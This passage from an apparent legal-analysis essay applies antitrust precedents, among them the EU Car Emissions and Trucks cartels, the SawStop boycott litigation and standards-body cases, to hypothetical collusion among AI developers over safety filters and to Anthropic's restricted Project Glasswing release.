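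The government sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), so Kessler did not have to resolve the antitrust question. RICO forbids running an organisation or a looser group through a pattern of listed crimes, in this case mail and wire fraud. The government had to prove that the companies worked together to deceive, but it did not have to define a market, show that competition had suffered or weigh the benefits of the companies' cooperation against its harms.

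Competition lawyers can therefore rely on the case for its facts but not for its legal conclusion. It shows that a judge can infer an informal understanding from memoranda written years apart at different companies, and can consider what a joint research body did as well as its official purpose. Whether an agreement to avoid research violates Section 1 is a separate question. A claimant would still have to connect the missing research to competition, perhaps by showing that smokers would have switched to a company with a credibly safer cigarette.

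### What would make an AI safety body similar

Suppose A, B and C set up a joint laboratory to improve their filters. It would start to resemble the carmakers' programme if its governing committee also decided when members could deploy what the laboratory produced. If A's filter were ready and the committee told A to wait for the others, the committee's role would be close to that of the AMA's engineering committee. Sharing data and engineers would not create this resemblance, even if the work went slowly.

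Other practices would bring it closer still. The members might rebuke B for announcing its results early, or offer E, the outside filter maker, a price they had agreed among themselves. They might tell regulators that no filter could work at scale before next year when their own tests indicated that A's already did. Minutes or messages about "holding the line" would be more damaging than anything in the laboratory's founding agreement, which would probably describe a lawful project.

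The cigarette case suggests a different danger, which is that A, B and C might agree not to test in their own laboratories whether their models can help design a pathogen, and leave the matter to a joint body that studies safer questions. Each would then avoid creating a record of damaging results. This agreement could do more harm than one to delay a filter, because no one would know which safeguards the models needed.

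Several differences weaken the comparison. California had a numerical limit on exhaust and a board that tested devices against it, so the government could show when approved equipment existed. Most AI safety techniques have no comparable official measure. A developer that delays adopting a filter may be hiding that it works, or may have found that it fails in ways outsiders have not noticed. A claimant would have more trouble telling the two apart than the Justice Department had with the crankcase device, which was already in use on cars in California.

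Outside suppliers of AI safety techniques may also be in a stronger position than the firms that made exhaust devices for new cars, which depended on the carmakers to install them. E can sell some filters directly to a hospital or bank, which can run them on requests and answers without A's help. A joint refusal by A, B and C would do less damage in those cases. E cannot bypass them in the same way for safety training, which only someone with access to the model can carry out.

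Some of the known conduct of frontier developers is evidence against collusion. The cigarette makers avoided evidence about their own products, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Nothing comparable to Sherman's memorandum has come to light about the Frontier Model Forum or any other AI safety body. However, the carmakers' internal papers became public only years after they were written, and only because a grand jury had demanded them.

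## Agreeing not to exceed the legal minimum: the European car cases

The American carmakers in the smog case never admitted to an agreement, but half a century later three German manufacturers admitted coordinating their use of a different exhaust-cleaning technology. On 8 July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces Article 101 for the EU, found in its *Car Emissions* decision that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had run a cartel. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Law Newsletter July 2021* (2021), the Commission had never before fined companies under Article 101 for an agreement that only limited technical development, without other restrictions such as price fixing.

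### How the tank limits the cleaning

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes much of this pollution. The car sprays AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water, into the exhaust, where heat turns the urea into ammonia. The ammonia then reacts with the nitrogen oxides on the surface of a catalyst. A Volkswagen statement in The Auto Channel's *The Crafter BlueTDI* (2009) described the products as harmless nitrogen and water.

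The car uses up AdBlue as it drives, so its tank needs refilling. A larger dose can remove more nitrogen oxides, up to a point, but it empties the tank sooner. The distance between refills is the tank size divided by the amount of AdBlue used per kilometre. Companies that agree on the tank size and the distance between refills have therefore also agreed on the average dose, even if they never mention how clean the exhaust should be.

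In 2009 the three German companies assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres, so a tank of 8 to 10 litres would last for 10,000 kilometres. VDA's *Emission reduction*, a page by the German car industry association, gives an average of about 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres for a passenger car. At that rate a 10-litre tank would last about 6,700 kilometres. The page describes a later generation of cars, so its figure doesn't prove that the 2009 assumption was wrong, but it suggests that a small tank leaves little room for a larger dose.

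### What the three companies agreed

Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* describes regular technical meetings that the companies held to develop SCR systems that would meet EU limits on nitrogen oxides. The Commission objected to what the companies agreed at some of these meetings, beginning on 25 June 2009, but not to the meetings' purpose.

On that day the carmakers agreed to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe, with a range of 10,000 kilometres. They had respectable reasons. According to the Polish version of the European Commission's official summary of the decision, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), a smaller tank left more space for other parts and made the car lighter, which lowered its fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions.

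But the companies also knew that, in some real driving conditions, various models could clean their exhaust better than the law required if they used more AdBlue. Stricter rules were likely to increase AdBlue consumption anyway. The companies signalled to one another that they would not try to do better than the standards in force. They also exchanged tank sizes, ranges and assumed consumption for their models. BMW, for instance, could use these figures to judge whether Daimler was planning a car that cleaned its exhaust more thoroughly.

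In 2011 the carmakers confirmed that they wanted to move to smaller tanks in the medium term. The coordination lasted until 1 October 2014, when they accepted at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform size. They never introduced uniform tanks or ranges, and the tanks in their cars remained much larger than the ones they had discussed.

### Why the Commission did not have to prove any effect

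That last fact would have been a serious obstacle if the Commission had needed to show that the agreement made cars dirtier. It did not need to, because it treated the coordination as a restriction by object. The carmakers coordinated only on technical matters, not on prices, costs or quantities, but the treaty's examples of prohibited agreements include those that limit technical development.

The theory depends on treating the legal limit as a minimum. Each carmaker could clean its exhaust only as much as the law required, or clean it more thoroughly and use the result to win customers. While BMW didn't know what Daimler would do, it had some reason to prepare a better system in case Daimler did the same. That reason was much weaker once the companies had assured one another that nobody would do more than the law required. The European Commission's competition department wrote in a letter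 to the parties that the conduct was by its very nature capable of restricting competition and limiting customer choice (*Case AT.40178*, 2021).

Most of the benefit of cleaner exhaust goes to people other than the car's buyer, so few buyers may choose a car for its low nitrogen oxide emissions. A weapons filter also mostly benefits other people, so an American claimant could struggle to prove that customers valued it. This is less of a problem under the Commission's approach, because the Commission does not have to show how many buyers would have switched.

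The Commission did not decide whether the cars met the emission standards, according to its announcement, which CleanTechnica republished as *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. The case is therefore separate from the scandal over software that cheated emission tests.

### The fines and the abandoned charge

The fines totalled €875,189,000. To calculate them, the Commission started from each company's 2013 sales of new diesel cars with SCR. It took 16% of that figure for each of the 5.27 years the infringement lasted and added another 16% as a deterrent. The starting amount therefore about equalled one year's relevant sales (0.16 × 5.27 + 0.16 ≈ 1.00).

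The Commission then reduced every company's fine by 20%, because it had not previously punished a cartel solely under the treaty clause on technical development. It gave each a further 10% reduction for settling. After these two reductions, BMW owed €372,827,000, or roughly 72% of a year's relevant sales. The Volkswagen group owed €502,362,000 after a further 45% reduction for supplying evidence. Daimler paid nothing because it reported the cartel first. *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, puts the fine Daimler avoided at about €727 million.

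In April 2019 the Commission had also accused the companies of coordinating to avoid or delay introducing particle filters, which catch soot, in petrol cars. It dropped this charge because the evidence was insufficient, according to the announcement reprinted on the *Antitrust* page of the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY).

Without that charge, the decision has narrower relevance to AI. An agreement to keep particle filters off cars would have been close to an agreement between A, B and C, the three imaginary frontier developers, not to deploy their filters at all. The conduct that the Commission did establish concerned how thoroughly each of the three carmakers would use a technique they all already used.

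### What the carmakers could still do together

When the Commission imposed the fines, its competition department also sent the parties the letter about other discussions the investigation had uncovered. The department listed eight kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further and explained why for each. The table compares these with steps A, B and C might take when working on their filters. The comparisons in the last column are analogies and have no official standing.

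| What the carmakers did together | Why officials did not pursue it | A similar step for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for AdBlue dosing | Each company supplied the data that set the dose in its own models | Write shared software for running filters, while each sets its own blocking threshold |
| Focused their joint work on liquid SCR | Each remained free to develop and sell other cleaning technologies | Study one type of filter together without promising to avoid others |
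| Standardised the neck of the AdBlue tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, which saved money | Adopt a common format for connecting filters to models |
| Wrote common specifications for parts | The specifications set minimum quality, and each company could demand more | Set a minimum accuracy for filters bought from suppliers |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could offer one product that suited all the cars | Agree on how suppliers should label training examples |
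| Discussed warnings that the tank was nearly empty | Buyers seemed unlikely to choose a car for its warnings, and common ones helped drivers who changed cars | Use the same message when a filter is temporarily out of service |
| Discussed a network for refilling AdBlue | The cars needed one, and the companies shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form | Plan a shared reporting service from combined usage figures |
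| Prepared a common position on future emission laws | The position was meant only to influence legislation | Submit joint comments on a proposed AI law |

The letter's recurring reasons are that the cooperation left each company free to go further and that it did not appear to make the cleaning less effective. The first row is perhaps the most useful for AI developers. The carmakers could write the dosing software together, but each had to choose the dose for its own cars. Similarly, A, B and C could build a filter together but should not decide together how much it will block.

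The entry on specifications distinguishes a minimum from a ceiling. If A, B and C agree to buy only filters that catch at least 95% of dangerous requests in a standard test, B can still demand 99%. If they agree not to ask for more than 95%, B has given up its freedom to compete, though the two agreements might look almost identical in the minutes of a meeting.

The carmakers' case weakens an argument that A, B and C could draw from the warning messages for standardising more than messages. They might argue that customers pay no attention to weapons filters, and customers lose little when every company handles a feature they ignore in the same way. The carmakers could have said much the same about nitrogen oxides, but the Commission still treated better cleaning as something on which they should compete.

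The letter allows joint lobbying, whereas the original American smog decree barred the carmakers from making joint statements to regulators about emission standards. But the letter does not allow companies to use a common position to coordinate what they do in the market. A, B and C could jointly tell legislators that a proposed deadline is too early, but they could not use the same meeting to agree that none of them will be ready before it.

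MLex, a legal news service, reported that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the letter would also guide companies outside the cartel. But the letter is only the view of the department's staff. The officials wrote that they had relied on the information available to them and that the letter was not a Commission decision, so a court would not have to follow it. The letter also refers companies to a regulation and guidelines from 2010 and 2011, which the Commission replaced in 2023.

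In a later letter, the Commission went further and gave advance guidance on a plan to set common technical specifications. Crowell's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* describes a proposal by APM Terminals, a port operator, for companies to buy electric container-handling equipment together and specify what it should do. According to Steptoe's *Guidance in uncharted territory*, the Commission gave weight to the fact that all operators could join on fair terms. The specifications were meant to help ports replace diesel machines, whereas the carmakers' agreed tank sizes limited exhaust cleaning.

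### Trucks and the timing of new technology

Competitors can also agree that none of them will meet a new standard before the legal deadline. In July 2016 the Commission adopted its *Trucks* decision against MAN, Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF. From 1997 to 2011, the companies had coordinated the list prices of medium and heavy trucks, when to introduce the technology needed to meet new EU emission standards, and how to pass on its cost. The fines totalled about €2.93 billion, and MAN paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

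The decision describes a meeting in April 1998 at which the companies agreed not to offer trucks that met the Euro 3 standard before it became compulsory. They also agreed on a range for how much extra to charge for those trucks. The agreement could harm buyers even if every company met the legal deadline. A haulage company that wanted a cleaner truck early, perhaps because its customers cared about pollution, could not get one from any member of the cartel.

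The equivalent for A, B and C would be to agree not to switch on a new safeguard until a law requires it. This is a variant of the common deployment date in which the legislature unwittingly sets the date. Such an agreement might be easy to keep, because everybody already knows the deadline and each company can explain its delay by pointing to the law.

*Trucks* is weaker authority than *Car Emissions* for agreements that concern only technology, because the truck makers had also coordinated prices. The Commission therefore did not need to decide whether the agreement on timing would have been a restriction by object on its own.

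### Recycling and the 85% figure

Vehicle recycling provides the simplest example of companies treating a legal minimum as a ceiling. Carmakers had to include information about recyclability in their advertising, and the law required at least 85% of a vehicle to be recyclable. In April 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that manufacturers had agreed not to advertise any figure above that minimum, even when the true figure was higher. All the manufacturers except Renault had also agreed not to tell customers how much recycled material their cars contained.

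The CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case* describes the evidence. The manufacturers had a written document, the "ELV Charta", named after end-of-life vehicles, which are cars ready to be scrapped. One of its purposes was to "avoid a competitive race" in advertising. Some manufacturers complained when others broke the agreement. The European carmakers' association, ACEA, chaired meetings and intervened against members that did not comply, and a British trade association settled a few disputes.

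The CMA also found a second agreement, under which manufacturers would not pay the firms that recycled their customers' old cars. It fined ten manufacturers and the two associations a total of £77,688,917. Mercedes-Benz, which had reported the agreements, paid nothing. The fines for the advertising agreement came to about £61.9 million, or 80% of the total. That share is only a rough measure of seriousness, because the companies' relevant turnover affected the amounts, but it shows that the advertising agreement was a substantial part of the case.

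On the same day, 1 April 2025, the European Commission fined fifteen carmakers and ACEA about €458 million for a parallel cartel in the EU. The cartel lasted from May 2002 to September 2017, according to Reuters' *VW, Stellantis and other carmakers hit with US$495mil EU cartel fine* (2025). Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million* reports that all the companies admitted taking part and that Mercedes-Benz avoided a fine of €35 million. The Commission concluded that one aim of the conduct was to reduce the competitive pressure on manufacturers to exceed their legal requirements, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cartels 2025* (2025).

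Carmakers could still build more recyclable cars under the recycling agreement, but it made such cars less useful for winning customers. The CMA warned that this kind of behaviour can weaken the incentive to invest. It made no finding about actual effects because it too treated the agreements as restrictions by object.

### When AI developers treat a duty or a code as a ceiling

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

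Signing the code is not joint withholding, even though competitors make the same commitments. Under the safety chapter, each developer writes its own framework, decides which levels of risk are acceptable and chooses suitable safeguards, which may include filters on a model's inputs and outputs. The chapter also encourages developers to improve on current methods. This leaves them considerable room to compete, and any agreement not to do so would be the developers' own decision.

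They could close it without mentioning safety. Suppose A, B and C meet to discuss how to implement the code and agree that a filter should add no more than a twentieth of a second to each answer and use no more than 2% of the computing power the answer needs. Both limits sound like ordinary engineering, and customers benefit from a filter that is fast and uses little computing power. But if a more thorough filter needs more time or power, the limits restrict how many dangerous requests any of their filters can catch, much as the tank size and refill distance restricted the dose of AdBlue. The case against A, B and C would be stronger still if their engineers knew that a slower filter worked better and assured one another that nobody would use it.

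They could also agree, as the truck makers did, not to introduce any safeguard until the authorities ask for it, or follow the recycling agreement and describe every model only as "compliant with the code". In the second case, a hospital would see three identical claims, even though B's filter might catch many more dangerous requests than C's.

The Commission's help in producing the code would be a poor defence for the developers. The EU courts generally excuse companies from Article 101 only if the law compels the conduct or leaves no room for competition, and the code does neither. The developers would be safer discussing with officials what an unclear commitment requires, as long as each remained free to do more.

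The analogy is weakest on the legal minimum. Carmakers had a figure of 85% and numerical limits on nitrogen oxides, so an authority could tell what it meant to exceed them. AI developers have duties to use appropriate safeguards and keep risks acceptable, and two honest experts might disagree about what those duties require. A, B and C could claim that they had only interpreted the duties together, so an authority would need messages or test results to show that they had agreed not to exceed them.

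This vagueness could also increase the harm. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with methods that reflect the state of the art. If most of the leading developers agree not to build a better test, officials may have no better test to cite. The agreement could then hold down the legal minimum, whereas the carmakers could not lower the limit on nitrogen oxides by fitting smaller tanks.

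### The objection that the companies settled

BMW complained that the case was unprecedented and that the Commission had still calculated the fine by the standards for classic cartels. The company said in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that the Commission had dropped most of its charges, and that the company's own fault was being too open about tank sizes, ranges and consumption. BMW still settled, as did Daimler and Volkswagen, so no EU court has reviewed the theory in *Car Emissions*. The recycling cases also ended in settlements.

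A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants a smaller fine and an end to a long case. A settlement is therefore weak evidence of how a court would have ruled. A judge might have asked whether talks about tanks that nobody built were harmful enough to condemn without evidence of effects, especially when small tanks saved fuel. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has warned authorities to interpret the category of restrictions by object narrowly.

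Still, *Car Emissions* carries more legal weight than the American smog decree, because the German companies acknowledged their part in an infringement and the Commission issued a decision that national courts in the EU may not contradict. The theory would not have failed for being new either. In *Lundbeck v Commission* (2021), a case about payments to delay cheaper medicines, the Court of Justice held that an agreement can be a restriction by object even if the Commission has never condemned that type of agreement.

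One truck maker, Scania, refused to settle, and the Commission fined it about €880 million in 2017. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2022, and the Court of Justice dismissed Scania's appeal in 2024. The infringement included coordination on the timing of emission technology, but prices were so prominent that the case leaves open whether a purely technical agreement would also be an infringement.

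South Korea's competition authority reached a similar conclusion about the German carmakers and announced fines of 42.3 billion won (about $33 million) in February 2023, according to Rappler's *South Korea fines Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi* (2023). An official quoted in Daum's *German carmakers fined over emissions collusion* said the companies had agreed not to use a more effective way of running SCR, which the supplier Bosch had suggested but which needed larger tanks. That account is closer to a joint refusal to adopt a technique than anything in the Commission's decision, though it is a regulator's finding, not a court's.

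American courts rejected claims about the same carmakers. Car dealers and consumers had alleged that the companies standardised their diesel emission systems and fixed prices. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the Sherman Act claims for good in October 2020 (A&O Shearman, *Third Time's Not A Charm*, 2020). A year later, a federal appeals court refused to revive the dealers' case because it found too few facts to make an overarching conspiracy plausible (Chiem, *9th Circ. Snuffs Dealers' German Car Co. Antitrust MDL*, 2021). The judges also said that violations of European law involving cars sold in Europe might not be actionable in the United States (Daily Journal, *Circuit panel won’t revive dealers’ suit against German carmakers*, 2021).

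Those rulings concerned what the claimants had alleged, so they do not make an agreement to stop at the legal minimum lawful in America. But they do mean that a claimant suing A, B and C in California could not rely on a European Commission decision alone. In the EU, a written promise that nobody will exceed the code would probably be a restriction by object, even if the developers contested that in court. An exchange of planned computing budgets would be harder to judge, because engineers might need those figures to build a filter together.

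## Shutting out outsiders: boycotts, standards and members-only access

The European carmakers limited their use of technology they already had. Competitors can also keep a safety technique off the market by refusing to deal with an outsider who owns it. The best-documented American example is an accusation by SawStop, a small company whose device stops a table saw's blade when it touches a person. SawStop sued the leading saw makers for a group boycott but lost in 2018 because it had sued too late, so no court decided whether the boycott had happened.

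### The saw and the licence talks

Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented the device in 1999. It detects when a person touches the blade, then stops and retracts it, so that a user who might have lost a finger should get only a small nick. Gass and his partners hoped to license the device to the big manufacturers and demonstrated a prototype at a trade show in August 2000. The Fourth Circuit, an appeals court, described the talks that followed in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), a ruling that took SawStop's allegations as true.

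SawStop asked for royalties of about 8% of a saw's wholesale price. Several manufacturers tested the device and got good results. Ryobi's lawyer wanted to adopt it as fast as possible, and a Black & Decker employee told Gass that a licence was inevitable.

The manufacturers also had doubts about the device that any of them could have reached independently. Nobody had tried it in the marketplace, and SawStop itself thought it might take until 2008 to fit it to every table saw. Users might stop using other protection. The device also did nothing to prevent kickback, in which a saw throws the wood back at the user.

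SawStop claims that in October 2000 a Black & Decker official warned it not to ask the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal product safety regulator, to make the device compulsory. If it did, he allegedly said, the industry would "get together and squish" SawStop. In November Gass demonstrated the device to the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade association. By his account, described in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc* (Eastern District of Virginia, 2016), the institute's lawyer then told the members that they could not collude and had to make their own decisions. They all went into another room. Gass thought they had gone there to collude, though the lawyer had just told them not to.

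### Why liability could be a motive

In many American states, people injured by a product can strengthen their case by showing that a safer design was feasible. If Bosch had sold saws with SawStop's device, a carpenter who lost a finger on a Ryobi saw could have cited the Bosch saw as evidence. As long as no major manufacturer sold one, all of them could argue that the device was unproven.

In February 2001 Gass and David Fanning, SawStop's vice president, heard a lawyer for Black & Decker discuss this problem at a conference. According to the Fourth Circuit's *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018), Fanning concluded that if nobody adopted the device, the industry could use that as evidence that it was not viable.

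Fear of liability makes an agreement more plausible than an ordinary commercial objection would. An 8% royalty gives Ryobi a reason to refuse a licence whatever Bosch does. But refusing does little to protect Ryobi from injury claims if Bosch accepts a licence, so Ryobi has a reason to want Bosch to refuse too. Frontier developers could have the same motive. If developer A deployed its weapons filter, victims of an attack planned with developer B's model might cite the filter as evidence that B could have prevented the attack.

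The evidence after 2004 weakens the theory. SawStop began making its own saws that year, which gave injured users a working example, but the big manufacturers still did not rush to take licences. SawStop answered that its sales were less than 1% of the market, so the manufacturers could still dismiss the device as a fringe product.

### The alleged understanding of October 2001

SawStop alleged that the table-saw manufacturers met separately during the institute's annual meeting in October 2001. According to SawStop, they first agreed that either all of them would adopt the technology or none would, and then settled on none. They also allegedly agreed to keep their discussions confidential and avoid leaving a paper trail.

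An agreement among manufacturers to adopt SawStop's device together would have saved fingers, but it could still have raised competition concerns. Each manufacturer would have given up its freedom to adopt the device before the others, and the group could have pressed SawStop for a lower royalty.

SawStop's licensing talks had all ended by June 2002. Ryobi had sent it a signed licence in January, with a royalty of 3% that could later rise to between 5% and 8%. SawStop asked for a correction to a minor ambiguity, and Ryobi's lawyer promised to make it, but Ryobi then stopped replying. Emerson broke off its talks at about the same time. Black & Decker offered a 1% royalty and wanted SawStop to take on liability for various risks.

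SawStop relied heavily on David Peot, a former Ryobi engineer who testified about the October meeting at an injury trial in 2010, but his testimony is also consistent with a more innocent explanation. The Fourth Circuit wrote that the institute's members had voted to pool their test data and develop a finger-sensing system to rival SawStop's. Peot also said that the manufacturers planned to use whatever technology worked best and that he could not remember any limitations. Developing a rival system together might have been lawful joint research, but a promise not to license SawStop's device would have been much harder to defend, because each company could have taken a licence while the research continued.

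### The 2015 ruling and Judge Wilkinson's dissent

SawStop sued in February 2014, and the trial judge dismissed the whole case that summer. In 2015 the Fourth Circuit voted two to one to revive the boycott claim against several manufacturers. The majority found that SawStop had described the alleged agreement in enough detail to make it plausible, including the meeting, at least six attendees and a majority vote. The defendants allegedly controlled 85% of the market.

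Judge Agee, writing for the majority, said that the alleged agreement came close to a classic boycott. He left open whether the per se rule applied, because the manufacturers and the trial judge had barely discussed it. The ruling is therefore good authority that an outsider can sue over a joint refusal to adopt its safety technique, but not that such a refusal is automatically illegal.

Judge Wilkinson dissented. He wrote that SawStop had named twenty-two defendants in its original complaint but described its dealings with only four, and that those four had behaved differently from one another. Ryobi had signed a licence three months after it supposedly agreed to refuse one. He thought each company could easily have rejected an expensive and unproven device on its own. In his view, SawStop was the one acting anticompetitively, by using litigation to seek a monopoly that it could not win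 by selling its product.

Ryobi's signed licence is Judge Wilkinson's best evidence, since a company that has just joined a boycott does not usually offer the target a contract. The majority replied that members of a boycott might use different excuses to avoid suspicion. That is possible, and Ryobi's sudden silence fits it, but by that reasoning almost any pattern of negotiation is consistent with a conspiracy. Judge Wilkinson also doubted that so many companies could keep a secret. In response, Judge Wynn pointed to the vitamin cartels of the 1990s, which involved 21 manufacturers and lasted more than a decade.

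Judge Wilkinson also worried that companies would stop discussing dangerous products at trade meetings for fear of lawsuits. Frontier developers might likewise fear being sued if they compare failures in their models. But SawStop based its claim on an alleged agreement not to license its device, and developers can discuss failures without agreeing on whose filter to buy.

### The settlements and the final defeat

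The builders' magazine Pro Remodeler reported that the manufacturers asked the U.S. Supreme Court in January 2016 to overturn the ruling. They were unsuccessful. Hitachi and Makita settled with SawStop that April, according to Law360's *SD3, LLC et al v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc. et al*. In October the trial judge ruled for Black & Decker, Bosch and Ryobi because SawStop had missed the four-year time limit for antitrust claims.

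SawStop argued that the manufacturers had hidden the boycott until Peot testified. But Gass had told a newspaper in 2004 that the manufacturers were colluding, and in 2006 SawStop consulted a law firm, which warned that the time limit might be a problem. Fanning had also become suspicious in 2003, when the Justice Department published a notice that the manufacturers were forming a joint venture to develop technology to prevent blade injuries.

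All three judges on the Fourth Circuit panel agreed in 2018 that SawStop had known enough to sue by 2003 at the latest. They didn't decide whether the manufacturers had concealed anything, because the claim was too late either way. The decision ended a claim for $200 million before trebling, according to Reinhart, a law firm that represented Ryobi. An inventor in SawStop's position must therefore act on its suspicions early, when the best evidence may still be in its rivals' files.

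SawStop also later withheld the technology, refusing licence requests from Black & Decker, Bosch and Ryobi between 2009 and 2013 because it feared losing sales of its own saws. Those sales had totalled more than $150 million by 2016. A single company may normally refuse to license its technology, and SawStop did so years before it publicly offered to give up a key patent. Its refusals still left buyers of other brands without the device, so the alleged boycott can't explain the whole delay.

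### How a standard can keep out a safer product

SawStop's other claims concerned Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private organisation that writes widely used safety standards. In December 2002 Gass asked UL to require the device on all table saws. UL referred his request to a panel that included the manufacturers' employees, and the proposal failed. SawStop alleged that the manufacturers had voted as a bloc and had later steered UL towards new rules for blade guards that raised SawStop's costs.

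All three judges rejected these claims in 2015. SawStop had not alleged that anyone subverted UL's normal procedures, and it could still sell its saws with UL's approval. UL had only declined to require every manufacturer to use the device. The American Antitrust Institute, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, had urged the court to let the claims proceed, arguing that competitors break the law when they corrupt a standards process to block a technology. Three U.S. Supreme Court cases support that principle, but the claimant in each relied on facts that SawStop could not.

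In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the American Gas Association refused its seal of approval to a gas heater that the manufacturer said was safer and more efficient than approved models. The manufacturer alleged that the association's tests were not objective and that competitors influenced them. It also alleged that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas to heaters without the seal, which made the product almost impossible to sell. The Supreme Court held that these allegations described a violation of Section 1 and let the case proceed.

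*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. After Hydrolevel won an important customer from the leading manufacturer, an executive there used his position on the society's boiler committee to arrange an inquiry about devices like Hydrolevel's. The reply, which the committee's chairman helped write, suggested that such devices were dangerous, and the manufacturer's salesmen used it to discourage customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers did with its apparent authority, even though the society gained nothing.

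*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned plastic pipe for electrical wiring, which was cheaper than steel pipe and less prone to short circuits. An expert panel had approved adding it to an influential electrical code. Steel interests then recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence the governments that adopt the code. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection for lobbying governments did not cover the company's conduct inside a private association, and left the jury's verdict against it in place.

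A body that certifies AI filters could run into the same problems. Suppose A, B and C sit on its committee and deny E a certificate even though E's filter passes every test. If cloud companies refuse to run uncertified filters, E would have a case much like *Radiant Burners*. If E is instead free to sell its filter but wants the body to make every developer buy it, E's position would be closer to SawStop's, and E would probably lose. The developers could in good faith prefer a standard that sets a level of protection and lets each company choose how to reach it.

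Similarly, the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a standard as normally lawful if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and outsiders can use it on fair terms.

### When members share a tool that outsiders lack

Companies can also share a protective tool among themselves and keep it from others. Suppose A, B and C combine their records of attacks on AI models into a warning service, and D, a smaller developer, asks to join. Refusing D is not necessarily illegal.

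The U.S. Supreme Court condemned a members-only arrangement in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press was a cooperative of about 1,200 newspapers that shared their news with each other but could not sell it to outsiders. Its rules made it much harder for a newspaper to join if it competed with a member. The Court held that the rules violated the Sherman Act, even though outsiders could buy news from other agencies. Each publisher could still choose to keep its own stories to itself, but the members could not agree to withhold all of their stories from competitors. The Associated Press did not have to admit every applicant, but it could no longer count competition with a member against an applicant.

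*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) gave such groups more freedom. About 100 office-supply shops ran a bulk-buying cooperative, which expelled one shop without explanation or a hearing. The shop lost its share of the cooperative's profits. The Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule because cooperatives need some rules for their members, and the expelled shop had not shown that this cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition.

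Under the 1985 test, the outcome depends largely on how badly D needs the service, as it does with a refusal to license a filter. If D could buy similar warnings elsewhere, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and might well allow the refusal. D would have a strong case if the service held records of almost all the known attacks. A, B and C would be in a better position if they admitted any developer that contributed its own records and could keep the shared ones secure, because neither condition depends on whether the applicant competes with them.

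### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. Roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026).

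Singh also argued that month that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting their models, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The project's membership gives some support to her antitrust warning. Google competes with Anthropic in developing frontier models, and CrowdStrike competes with other security companies that may not have had access to the model. If a rival of CrowdStrike found fewer weaknesses because it lacked the model, it could lose customers.

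Still, the project differs from the Associated Press, whose member newspapers pooled the news each had gathered and agreed to keep it from their competitors. Mythos belongs to Anthropic, which can normally choose its own customers. Its contracts with the members are agreements under Section 1, but a court would ordinarily judge a supplier's contract with a customer under the rule of reason. The case for a boycott would be stronger if Google and Microsoft had agreed with Anthropic to keep a competitor out, or if CrowdStrike had insisted on a rival's exclusion as a condition of taking part, but nothing public shows that either happened.

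An excluded security company would also have to show that it needed Mythos to compete. It could cite Anthropic's statement that the model could find and exploit weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human researchers. But outsiders could use Claude Security, an Anthropic product that searches code for weaknesses with the company's publicly available models, and Anthropic offered trusted security teams the search tools it had developed for the project's members. Outsiders also benefit when a member repairs software that they use, whereas SawStop's device protected only people whose saw had one.

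Anthropic restricted the model because its skill at finding software weaknesses can also be used for attacks. A model that helps Microsoft find a weakness in Windows could help a criminal find it before Microsoft has had time to repair it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called the restricted release public-spirited.

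The project's results support the warning, though Anthropic reported them itself. By 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand serious weaknesses, according to an update in *Project Glasswing* (2026). If that figure is roughly right, releasing the model to everyone in April would have let attackers find many weaknesses to exploit.

The risk of attack justifies limiting access, but not every choice about whom to admit. An organisation that maintains widely used software has a better claim to early access than a company that only wants to advertise it. If Anthropic admitted CrowdStrike but refused an equally secure rival with similar customers, the risk of attack would not explain the difference. A limit on numbers might explain it, since Anthropic may have been able to supervise only a few dozen organisations at first.

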